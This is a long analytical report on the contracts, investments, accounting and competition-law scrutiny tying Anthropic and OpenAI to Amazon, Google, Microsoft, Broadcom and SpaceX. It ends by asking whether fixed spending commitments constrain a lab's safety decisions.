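Musk is right that both companies face risk. Anthropic accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, so SpaceX could not easily replace it. But in a shortage, Anthropic would find it very hard to get that much capacity elsewhere in 90 days. The SpaceX contracts protect Anthropic well against falling demand for its models but poorly against rising prices for computing power. A long contract with a minimum normally does the opposite, because it gives the customer a more dependable supply.

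### Google's and Amazon's staged investments in Anthropic

Google and Amazon also pay money to Anthropic, some of it in tranches, which are instalments of an investment. A milestone is a target or event that triggers payment of a tranche. Cloud contracts sometimes also use "tranche" to mean a block of computing capacity, as Microsoft's contract with Anthropic does.

In March 2026 Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares in Anthropic and to provide up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. Google's conditions include targets for Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. If Anthropic misses a target, Google can postpone the payment tied to it. According to Zinner, Anthropic said it had exceeded the targets in the past, and it had not drawn any of the $20 billion by 30 June.

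The amount still available may now be smaller. Google had an option to buy shares alongside the public offering, and using it would reduce the $20 billion by up to $10 billion. Anthropic (2026) named Google among seven companies that together bought about $26.0 billion of its stock when it went public, but did not say how much each one bought.

Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of the same kind of preferred shares in April and agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, available in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under its contracts with Amazon. As Zinner describes them, the two agreements total $30 billion for Google and $20 billion for Amazon, less than the $40 billion and $25 billion the press reported in the spring.

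*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic left the revenue targets and the units of capacity out of the published contracts. Investors therefore can't calculate how close Anthropic is to missing a target or reaching the next milestone.

The two kinds of milestone would work differently if sales of Claude fell, whether because of competition or because Anthropic had held back a model. Google could postpone its investment just when Anthropic needed it most. Amazon's investment doesn't depend on sales in this way, so it would continue as capacity arrived. But Anthropic would have to pay for that capacity, perhaps with too few customers to use it.

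### Shares without votes and caps without much force

Amazon and Google hold non-voting Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as the Class A shares that the public bought. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N shares generally become Class A when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, such as a pension fund, which could then vote them.

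Contractual ownership caps limit Amazon to 12% of Anthropic and Google to 14.99%. If converting a loan into shares would take either investor over its cap, the excess remains an interest-free loan. Each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps give Anthropic little protection against a larger holding. They are more useful to the investors, which can provide money without automatically taking a larger stake than they want, such as one that might attract competition regulators.

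Amazon's projected 14.7% stake after the public offering is above its cap. The figure may be based on the assumption that Amazon would waive the cap, or it may include shares that Amazon would get only by converting its loans.

### Amazon's convertible notes

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. Amazon holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free notes from Anthropic that did not convert as planned because conversion would have taken Amazon above its cap.

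Anthropic's value has risen so much that the right to convert is now worth far more than the loan. On 30 September Anthropic valued the notes at $130.5 billion, or $70.91 a share, while Amazon valued the same notes at $146.2 billion, or $79.44 a share, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Both valuations imply about 1.84 billion shares. If Anthropic still owed $6.2 billion on that date, Amazon had lent it about

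$6.2 billion / 1.84 billion shares ≈ $3.37

for each share it could receive, and the public paid $83 a share in November.

The notes also explain much of Anthropic's reported loss. Anthropic accounts for them as a debt, which grows as the shares they could turn into become more valuable. It has to record that growth as a loss even though it pays nothing. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion came from changes in the value of notes and similar instruments. Its operating loss was $693 million.

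When the notes fall due, Amazon can choose to be repaid by set-off, which subtracts what Amazon owes Anthropic from what Anthropic owes Amazon. Cloud companies often owe Anthropic money because they collect payments from many of its customers and pass them on. Suppose Amazon owed Anthropic $2 billion under contracts that allowed set-off, while Anthropic owed Amazon $6.2 billion on the notes. Amazon could keep the $2 billion and ask for only $4.2 billion in cash.

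At today's share price, Amazon would gain much more by converting the notes than by taking repayment. Set-off is useful to Amazon mainly if Anthropic's shares collapse. Anthropic might then be short of cash, but Amazon could recover part of its loan from money Amazon already held, while other lenders waited to be paid.

### Broadcom's notes for chip rent

The chip company Broadcom leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary, which can pay the quarterly rent by giving Broadcom notes instead of cash. The agreement, in force since 31 March 2026, covers up to $42 billion. Anthropic can use the notes only for the rent, so Broadcom provides no cash under the agreement.

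The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a breach period. Every quarter, the interest is added to the debt. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent with a 9% note and the debt stayed unpaid for five years, it would owe

$1 billion × (1 + 0.09/4)^20 ≈ $1.56 billion.

At 13%, it would owe about $1.90 billion. Anthropic can use the chips before it has earned the money to pay for them, but delaying payment is expensive.

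### Amazon's $50 billion for OpenAI

Amazon was due to pay OpenAI the first $15 billion of its $50 billion investment by 31 March 2026. GeekWire worked out the terms for the rest from securities filings, which list the exact amount as $34,999,999,447.98. This is slightly less than $35 billion because Amazon had to buy a whole number of shares, so the companies had evidently already agreed the share price.

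Amazon could buy the remaining shares whenever it wanted, and either of two events would require it to. The first was a "Mandatory Funding Event", a term whose definition is redacted in the published filing. Amazon would have five business days to pay after such an event. The second was notice from OpenAI that it had confidentially filed to go public. Amazon would then have to pay within four weeks of the notice or five business days after the public filing, whichever came later.

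Amazon's obligation was due to expire on 31 December 2028. It would also end if the companies terminated their Joint Collaboration Agreement, an unpublished contract signed on the same day as the cloud deal. OpenAI could therefore have lost the $35 billion if the commercial partnership broke down. If either company broke its promise about the shares, the other could ask a court to enforce it. Damages could not exceed the amount Amazon had yet to invest.

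Some journalists guessed that the blacked-out event was the achievement of AGI, as in Microsoft's old contract with OpenAI. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". That makes the guess less likely but doesn't rule it out, because AGI could trigger a payment without ending the deal.

By July 2026 Amazon had paid the full $50 billion, more than two years before the deadline. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI had met the conditions by then. The payment doesn't show that it had, because Amazon was free to pay early, and outsiders can't check an event whose definition is secret. Amazon may also have had a reason to buy before OpenAI went public, because it would then get preferred stock instead of common stock. Preferred stock normally ranks ahead of common stock if a company fails.

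OpenAI has already received this tranche, so it can no longer lose the money by delaying a model. Anthropic is still due up to $15 billion from Amazon and at least $10 billion from Google if it meets their conditions.

### Counting cloud sales in full or net

Anthropic made 32% of its revenue through cloud marketplaces in 2024, 47% (about $2.16 billion) in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese account of a Reuters report. Reuters estimated that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million in fees on the 2025 sales, or 16 cents per dollar.

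Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue and the partner's fee as a marketing cost, which is called gross reporting. A company that reports net counts only what it keeps after the partner's share. Under accounting rules, the choice depends on whether the company provides the service to the customer itself, as a "principal", or arranges for somebody else to provide it, as an "agent". Anthropic considers itself the principal because it sets the prices and is responsible for delivering the service.

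This differs from OpenAI's old terms with Microsoft, under which OpenAI counted only its 20% share. For example, suppose a customer spends $100 through a cloud and running the model costs $50.

| | Anthropic's gross method | The same sale reported net | OpenAI's arrangement before 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's reported revenue | $100 | $84 | $20 |
| Fee recorded as a cost | $16 | None | None |
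| Lab's computing cost | $50 | $50 | None |
| Left for the lab | $34 | $34 | $20 |

Reporting the sale net would lower Anthropic's revenue but leave its profit unchanged. OpenAI's figure is lower partly because Microsoft ran the models and kept most of the money.

Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was about $4.59 billion. If it had subtracted the marketplace fees, it would have reported about $4.23 billion, or 8% less. If it had sold through clouds on OpenAI's old terms, it would have reported about $2.86 billion, but it would also have paid much less for computing. To compare the labs, investors need to know how each one counts its sales and who pays to run the models.

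Reuters reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had told investors and staff that Anthropic's method inflated its revenue by billions of dollars. The fees for 2025 were far too small for that. But in July Anthropic announced annualised revenue of $65 billion. If 48% of that came through clouds and the fee was still 16%, the fees would come to

$65 billion × 0.48 × 0.16 ≈ $5.0 billion a year.

OpenAI's claim is therefore plausible for annualised revenue, though the word "inflated" is unfair if Anthropic is the principal. Anthropic has a good case that it is, since it sets the prices and pays for the computing. The case is weaker for Bedrock, where AWS runs the models in accounts that Anthropic can't access.

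Investors have tried to convert one lab's figures to the other's method but concluded that they lacked the information to do it accurately, according to 董's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏*, a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, considers either method acceptable in principle if a company uses it consistently.

Annualised revenue projects the sales of a short period, such as a month, over a full year, so a growing company's annualised revenue is higher than what it earned over the past year. Anthropic reported annualised revenue of more than $9 billion around the end of 2025, about twice its actual revenue for that year. OpenAI expected actual revenue of about $35 billion in 2026, half the annualised figure it hoped to reach by December. Comparing annualised revenue with a year's computing bill therefore makes a growing company's finances look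 better than they are.

### The charge of circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, such as an AI lab, which uses the money to buy the supplier's products. The supplier reports those purchases as revenue, and its shares may rise. The lab can point to its new computing capacity when it seeks a higher valuation, and a higher valuation increases the value of the supplier's stake. Critics worry that both companies can appear to be growing while the money only moves between them.

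Something similar happened in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers such as Lucent lent young phone companies money to buy the makers' equipment. The sales were real, but the makers lost heavily when many of those customers failed.

A simple test is to compare what a cloud company has promised to invest in a lab with what the lab has promised to spend on the company's services.

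| Investor and lab | Investment under the recent agreements | Lab's spending commitment | Investment as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and OpenAI | $50 billion | $138 billion | 36% |
| Google and Anthropic | Up to $30 billion | At least $121.3 billion | 25% |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Up to $20 billion | At least $110.0 billion | 18% |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | At least $44.9 billion | 11% |

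Even if the labs spent every dollar of these investments with the companies that invested it, they would still have to find most of the money for their commitments elsewhere. The table understates the cloud companies' contributions because it leaves out older investments, such as Amazon's in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024. Broadcom's arrangement is much more circular than any of these because its notes can cover the whole rent for a time. Broadcom supplies chips, and the company using them promises to pay later.

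Defenders of the deals reply that real customers pay for the capacity. Anthropic's recent results support this. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $16.96 billion and spent $9.86 billion, or 58% of that, on computing and infrastructure. Subtracting marketplace fees at the 2025 rate would leave about $15.6 billion, still far more than it spent on computing. Kahn reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half of the year came from business customers who pay according to use. These customers have little reason to keep paying for answers from Claude that they don't want.

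The reply would have been much less convincing in the first quarter of 2025, when Anthropic's computing costs were 251% of its revenue. Investors had to cover most of those costs, and Amazon and Google were among the largest investors.

It is also less convincing about the future. The $69.8 billion that Anthropic owes in the 12 months from September is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and that excludes staff costs. Its computing costs grew 77% in that quarter, while its revenue grew 47%. To meet its commitments, Anthropic has to keep growing or use the money it has raised.

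Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less with it than it has committed to spend with its suppliers. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, equal to 4% of its minimum commitments to the three clouds. Two customers each accounted for 12% of its revenue in 2025, and most of its large customers can cut their spending at any time. Anthropic has tried to reduce this risk by offering lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums.

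Public investors have made Anthropic less dependent on its suppliers' money. They paid about $91.6 billion in its November offering, while Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and three other chip companies paid about $26.0 billion for Class N stock. Those seven companies therefore provided 22% of the money Anthropic raised that month.

Outsiders have trouble tracing the money between these companies. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which were disclosed by name in both. Alphabet, for example, refers to a large cloud customer only as "a private company". An investor who reads only Alphabet's accounts would have to work out that Google also owns part of this customer.

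Some suppliers would suffer much more than others if Anthropic couldn't pay. Cape Fear Advisors found that each contract's yearly value equalled 1.5% of the supplier's revenue for Amazon, 2.1% for Microsoft and 4.1% for Alphabet, but 63% for SpaceX and about 23 times revenue for Nscale, a young data centre company. The three big clouds could survive losing Anthropic as a customer, but a company like Nscale might not.

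Amazon has more at risk as an investor in Anthropic than as its supplier. At the end of September, Amazon valued its holdings in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic must spend on Amazon's services by 2036. If Anthropic struggled to meet that minimum, Amazon might lose more by insisting on payment and damaging the company than by giving it extra time.

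## When competition law treats an investment as control

Amazon owns a large part of Anthropic, supplies it with chips and sells its models, but has almost no vote in how it is run. Authorities in Britain, the EU and the United States have examined partnerships like this one. Most of their powers over mergers depend on how much control an investor gains. The authorities measure control differently, so one may be able to review an investment that another cannot.

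### How much control each authority looks for

In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives an investor any of three levels of control. The lowest, material influence, is the ability to sway a company's policy, which means its behaviour in its market, including its strategy and commercial aims. An investor might have this influence through vetoes, for example, or because the company depends on it. De facto control is the ability to determine that policy without a majority of the votes, and legal control normally means having the majority. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, a move from one level to a higher one also counts as a new deal.

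Under its guidance, the CMA considers a holding of more than 25% of the votes likely to give material influence, and it may examine holdings of 15% or more. Google's stake in Anthropic is capped by contract at 14.99%, just below the 15% threshold.

The European Commission can review a deal only if it gives the investor lasting decisive influence, meaning the power to determine a company's strategic decisions or to block them. A veto over the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers is normally enough, but a veto that only protects the investor's money, such as one over issuing new shares, is not.

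American law can block an investment even if it doesn't give the investor control. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids buying any part of a company's stock or assets if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. It exempts stock bought solely for investment, as long as the owner doesn't use it to reduce competition. The duty to notify the authorities before a large purchase is narrower, applying mainly to voting shares and assets. Section 8 forbids the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, unless the overlap in their business is small. The authorities don't have to prove that the shared director did any harm.

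| Test | What brings a deal under it | Whether non-voting shares can be enough |
|---|---|---|
| UK merger control | Material influence or more, plus enough business in the UK | Only together with other sources of influence |
| EU merger control | Lasting decisive influence, plus high turnover | Only together with the power to decide or block strategy |
| US Clayton Act, section 7 | Any purchase of stock or assets that may substantially lessen competition | Yes |
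| US premerger notification | A large purchase of voting shares or assets | Generally no |
| US Clayton Act, section 8 | One person serving as director or officer of two competitors | Shareholdings don't matter |

Suppose a cloud company buys 30% of a lab in non-voting shares, has no veto over its plans and supplies 90% of its chips. The CMA could find material influence if the lab would change its plans for fear of losing the chips. The European Commission would probably not find decisive influence, because the cloud company could put pressure on the lab but couldn't block its decisions. In the United States, the FTC or the Justice Department could challenge the purchase without showing that the cloud company had any control over the lab. But they would have to prove that the purchase was likely to harm competition, and the companies probably wouldn't have had to tell them about the deal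 in advance.

Companies often don't have to report large deals under the American notification rules. The FTC staff cite an earlier study which found that five big technology companies had completed 616 transactions in about a decade without having to report them. Of these, 94 were above the size at which companies must normally report a deal.

### Amazon and Google as investors in Anthropic

In September 2024 the CMA decided it had no power to review Amazon's investment in Anthropic. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes $4 billion of notes convertible into non-voting shares, Amazon's role as Anthropic's main cloud provider, a long-term commitment to offer Claude on Bedrock, and a licence for Amazon to use Claude in its own services. Amazon could also consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA considered all of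 these capable of contributing to material influence, but did not decide whether they did, because Anthropic did too little business in Britain.

At the time, the CMA could review a deal only if the target's UK turnover was above £70 million or if the two companies together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million. The CMA tried various descriptions of what both companies sold, but their combined share didn't reach 25% under any of them. The second test also requires the companies to supply the same product or service, so it was badly suited to a deal between a supplier and its customer. For example, if Amazon had 40% of British cloud computing and Anthropic sold none, the deal would add nothing to Amazon's share and wouldn't qualify.

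Parliament changed the rules from January 2025. The turnover threshold is now £100 million. The CMA can also review a deal if one company supplies at least 33% of some product or service in the UK and has UK turnover above £350 million, and the other does some business there. Anthropic would very probably meet the turnover test today, since £100 million is about 3% of its worldwide revenue in 2025. For a new investment, the CMA would then have to decide the question it left open in 2024.

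In November 2024 the CMA went further in its decision on Google and found that it had no material influence over Anthropic. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Google had non-voting shares, convertible notes, contracts to supply computing and sell Claude, and consultation rights like Amazon's. The consultation rights came from a side letter (an additional private agreement), whose first version dated from October 2022. The CMA learned of them only in April 2024, during its inquiry into Amazon.

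The CMA's reasoning depended largely on Anthropic having alternatives. Anthropic bought computing from Amazon as well as Google, sold its models through several channels and raised money from a range of investors. Google had no board seat, and other investors had similar consultation rights but might want different things. None of the supply or funding agreements required Anthropic to get Google's consent for a commercial decision. Most contact between the two companies was technical, and the CMA found no evidence in their internal documents that Anthropic deferred to Google.

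This reasoning works well when Amazon and Google want different things from Anthropic, but less well when their interests coincide. For instance, both would lose business if Anthropic moved most of its computing to its own data centres, and having two suppliers would then give Anthropic little protection. The CMA examined the two partnerships in separate inquiries and didn't assess what the investors could do together.

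### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA's inquiry into Microsoft came after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back four days later. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who wanted to follow him, so the CMA suspected that Microsoft might have gained control of OpenAI. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft accepted during the inquiry that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA therefore had to decide whether that influence had increased to de facto control.

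The CMA concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the dispute over Altman. OpenAI's board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice of his dismissal. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but most of OpenAI's staff had also threatened to resign. Altman consulted Microsoft about the new board, but Microsoft didn't have a decisive role in choosing the members.

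The evidence from ordinary business was stronger. The CMA found that Microsoft had used its position as the largest investor to influence OpenAI's commercial policy, and that its control of OpenAI's computing supply let it exert significant pressure. OpenAI had first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence, but in September 2024 it described levers that Microsoft held over five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used them. The published decision blacks out most of the details. In one 2023 case, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration didn't go ahead.

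OpenAI had also acted against Microsoft's interests by finding new investors, buying computing from others and making deals with third parties. In January 2025 the companies ended Microsoft's exclusive right to supply new computing capacity. Six weeks later, the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but not control, and it gave particular weight to the end of this exclusivity. The case would have been closer if the CMA had decided before the change.

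The CMA had no power to review the partnership because there had been no change of control. It added that it had not found the partnership free of competition concerns. The CMA's official case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), shows that the formal inquiry opened on 4 March 2025 and closed the next day, 15 months after the CMA first invited comments.

The CMA saw no reason to investigate Microsoft's influence over OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI wasn't selling anything in Britain. By the time OpenAI mattered, the CMA had missed the deadline, which is normally four months after a deal is completed or its main facts become known. An investor that gains influence over a small lab can therefore add money and contracts for years without facing a merger review, as long as it never reaches control. Microsoft took its 27% stake in the restructured OpenAI after the CMA's decision,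 and that stake would count as a new deal only if it raised Microsoft's level of control. Likewise, if Amazon already had material influence over Anthropic in 2024, another investment that left its level of influence unchanged wouldn't qualify for review.

A company can come under UK merger control without buying shares. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepted jurisdiction over Microsoft's 2024 deal with the AI developer Inflection because Inflection's core team moved to Microsoft and Microsoft gained access to Inflection's technology, according to Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships*. The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection had little business in the UK. In Microsoft's partnership with the French lab Mistral, by contrast, the CMA found no dependency that would let Microsoft influence Mistral's policy.

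### What the American study found

The FTC's January 2025 staff study covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff described the companies' rights but didn't decide whether any of those rights amounted to control. They also removed most names, so readers often can't tell which partnership a finding concerns.

At least one agreement let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. At least one effectively prevented the lab from releasing a new model through its own API before launching it on the partner's cloud. Under that agreement, the lab couldn't attract customers to its own service by offering substantially better models there.

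The FTC staff also found that the companies often saw investment and spending as linked, although one cloud company had publicly called them separate. One document listed the lab's large spending commitment first among the strategic reasons for the partnership. Another described the risk as small because the cloud company could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if the lab ran out of money.

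Some cloud companies received very detailed information. One saw its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue trends, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Another called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" for predicting what infrastructure AI would need.

Besides the use of confidential information to build competing products, the FTC staff identified two other possible harms:

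- Cloud companies might limit other labs' access to chips or concentrate skilled staff in a few firms. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods.
- Labs might find it too expensive to change suppliers. OpenAI's public code suggests it was still moving to Azure 17 months after agreeing to do so.

Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the FTC's press release that partnerships could create lock-in and deprive start-ups of what they need. Andrew Ferguson, who succeeded her three days after the study appeared, partly dissented, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak. Ferguson (2025) wrote in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that AI could drive innovation and economic growth. The new leadership still scrutinized the cloud companies, continuing a broad investigation of Microsoft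 that had begun in late 2024.

### What authorities and courts have done since

American authorities have also used two court cases to address ties between cloud companies and labs. The first was Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Reid Hoffman, an investor, sat on both boards for more than three years before leaving OpenAI's in 2023, and Microsoft listed OpenAI as a competitor in its 2024 annual report. In January 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department took no position on the facts but told the court that a claim under section 8 doesn't automatically end when a shared director leaves.

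The second was the Justice Department's case against Google over internet search. In November 2024 the department proposed a remedy that would have forced Google to sell its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would harm it and help larger rivals. The department dropped the demand in March 2025, citing the risk of unintended consequences for AI, and asked only for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. Non-voting shares therefore did not guarantee Google protection in the United States, but the department was reluctant to force a sale that might weaken a competitor.

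In Britain, the CMA finished a separate investigation of the cloud market in July 2025. It found that AWS and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of UK spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. DCD's *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation* reported that the two companies faced further investigations into whether they had "strategic market status". The CMA can give this status to a company with lasting power in a digital market and then set rules for its conduct, without first finding that a merger has taken place.

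On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft this status for its business software. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026). Ingham's *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (2026) reports that the regulator cited barriers to switching and is looking at bundling and at rivals to Copilot. The proposal doesn't cover cloud infrastructure. Computer Weekly's opinion article *The UK cannot afford a box-ticking solution to cloud dominance* argues that the CMA quickly needs enforceable commitments there too, because large technology companies often find ways around regulators' orders.

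The European Commission closed its merger inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI in June 2024, after concluding that Microsoft hadn't acquired lasting control. It then asked about the exclusivity terms, which it can examine under other competition rules without showing control.

On 8 December 2026, the European Commission designated AWS and Azure under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes special duties on large platforms. They are the first cloud services to receive this status (European Commission, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). According to Kirkwood (*AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud Markets*, 2026), the companies have six months to comply. They must make data easier to move and let users switch between software services offered through their clouds, or risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide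 turnover. A third investigation, into whether the DMA suits cloud computing at all, is still open.

The DMA also bars Amazon and Microsoft from using confidential data that business customers generate on a designated service to compete with those customers. If Bedrock counts as part of the designated AWS service, this could stop Amazon from using Anthropic's sales data there to improve its own models. The rule would be harder to apply to information that Anthropic hands over under an investment agreement. The Act also requires Amazon and Microsoft to tell the Commission about planned acquisitions of digital businesses, but it uses the EU merger definition of control, so they do not have to report most non-voting stakes.

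By December 2026, none of these authorities had publicly found that an investment gave a cloud company control over OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Whether the tests miss too much

The CMA's findings support stricter review. It found that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI, but the CMA couldn't consider whether that pressure harmed competition. Tests based mainly on votes and vetoes don't account for what a supplier can achieve by delaying chips, or what a competitor can learn from weekly sales figures.

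Defenders argue that the investments fund competition that wouldn't otherwise exist. The CCIA (2024), a technology industry association, told the CMA that Amazon had only a minority stake, that the deal wasn't exclusive and that Anthropic remained a separate company. Amazon claimed more broadly in The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic* that its investment helped "spur entry and competition in generative AI".

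The growth of OpenAI and Anthropic supports Amazon's claim, since both sell models that compete with their investors' models. But an investment can discourage the investor from competing. The FTC staff found that executives at one cloud company had agreed it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when the company had already invested in a lab. This reluctance doesn't seem to have lasted, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all now develop their own models.

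There is much less evidence about prices. The labs received some discounts much larger than those the cloud companies advertised, which helped them compete but may have put other labs at a disadvantage. The FTC staff couldn't compare these discounts with what other large customers had negotiated privately. In its cloud investigation, the CMA found that AWS and Microsoft had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital, which suggests that customers pay too much for cloud services. But much of that profit came before the large AI deals, so the partnerships can't explain it. Neither authority measured whether the deals had made models cheaper or more expensive for customers.

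The evidence on switching clouds differs between labs and their customers. OpenAI and Anthropic now use several clouds, which supports the case for restraint, though OpenAI first had to negotiate with Microsoft for years. Cloud customers rarely switch. Woollacott (2026), in *AWS and Microsoft ordered to bring cloud services in line with DMA*, reports the European Commission's view that proprietary technical features lock them in. In early 2025 the CMA noted that access to AI models wasn't yet a strong reason for customers to choose a cloud. The clouds have since become more important to the labs, and nearly half of Anthropic's revenue now comes through them.

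This evidence supports closer review of the contracts more than it supports forcing cloud companies to sell their shares. If Google sold its stake in Anthropic, it would still supply the lab's chips, and Anthropic would still have to meet its spending commitment. Regulators would address the harms more directly, and leave the lab's funding in place, if they banned agreements that restrict when a lab can release a model on its own service, or limited who at a cloud company can see a lab's sales figures.

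## Whether the deals leave a lab free to act on its own judgement

The CMA found that Microsoft did not control OpenAI but could put significant pressure on the lab's commercial decisions. A lab can therefore be formally independent, meaning that its partner has no votes, board seats or vetoes that would let it settle a disagreement itself, and still find it hard to refuse the partner. A lab is independent in practice if it can refuse and still pay its bills, get enough chips and keep its staff for as long as the disagreement lasts.

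Formal power and practical power don't always go together. In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had full formal control of the company, but it had to reverse its dismissal of Altman within days. In 2025 Microsoft had a formal right to approve OpenAI's restructuring, but OpenAI had grown important enough to win more freedom when the two negotiated it.

### Votes and vetoes at Anthropic and OpenAI

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic but normally can't vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and shareholders elect the other three. The seven founders can choose those three alone, because their holding company owns a single share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the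 share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

The trust can't stop a release directly, but it can replace the directors it elected, who can stop a release if they win a board vote. Anthropic's directors have to balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people affected by the company, and the responsible development of AI, but no rule sets how much weight each should get. Under the charter in force before the share offering, Anthropic had to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous contributor loops. Such a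 requirement would matter if a cloud partner asked for its own copy of the weights.

Other people can overrule the trust. In May 2026 the legal scholars Fried and Reiter described a "kill switch" that let a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders, of undisclosed size, end the trust's control. They argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) that this makes the structure more stable, because trustees who could lose their positions will avoid extreme decisions. But investors might consider a long safety delay extreme. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust once the company was listed.

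Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price. They have all pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about $4 billion each. The people who can overrule the trust therefore have a large financial interest in Anthropic's growth, although the founders also started the company out of concern about AI safety.

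Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its four current members are the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. None of them has made a career of AI safety research, unlike Paul Christiano, one of the original five trustees. The criticism is fair, but holding back a profitable model may require experience of political and financial pressure as much as technical expertise.

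The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has more direct powers. It appoints every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. The attorneys general of Delaware and California made these powers a condition of letting OpenAI restructure in October 2025. They also required the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has followed the restructuring, considers this duty the most important of the 20 concessions the attorneys general obtained.

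The Foundation is less independent of the company. At first, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the chair of the safety committee, stay off that board. Unlike Anthropic's trust, the Foundation also has a financial interest in the company. It owned 26% after the restructuring, so a delay that reduced OpenAI's value would reduce the money available for its charitable work.

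OpenAI could also try to renegotiate these terms. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried says he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement because its structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation.

### The argument from fixed payments

Neither lab's structure lets a cloud partner vote down a safety decision. The main argument that the deals nevertheless limit a lab's freedom concerns money, and it has four steps:

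1. A lab with minimum spending commitments has to make fixed payments, whatever it does with its models.
2. These payments are so large that the lab can meet them only if its revenue grows quickly.
3. Delaying or restricting a model reduces revenue.
4. The commitments therefore make it harder for the lab to delay or restrict a model for safety reasons.

Anthropic's payments are mostly fixed, since it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts even if it releases nothing. OpenAI may have similar obligations, but it hasn't published most of its contract terms.

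Anthropic can make its next payments without fast growth. With the money from its share sales, it has about $249 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough for more than three years of payments at the current rate of about $70 billion a year.

Anthropic's commitments total roughly $900 billion, so it still has to get about $650 billion from customers or new investors to make the later payments. It can withstand one delay much more easily than a series of them.

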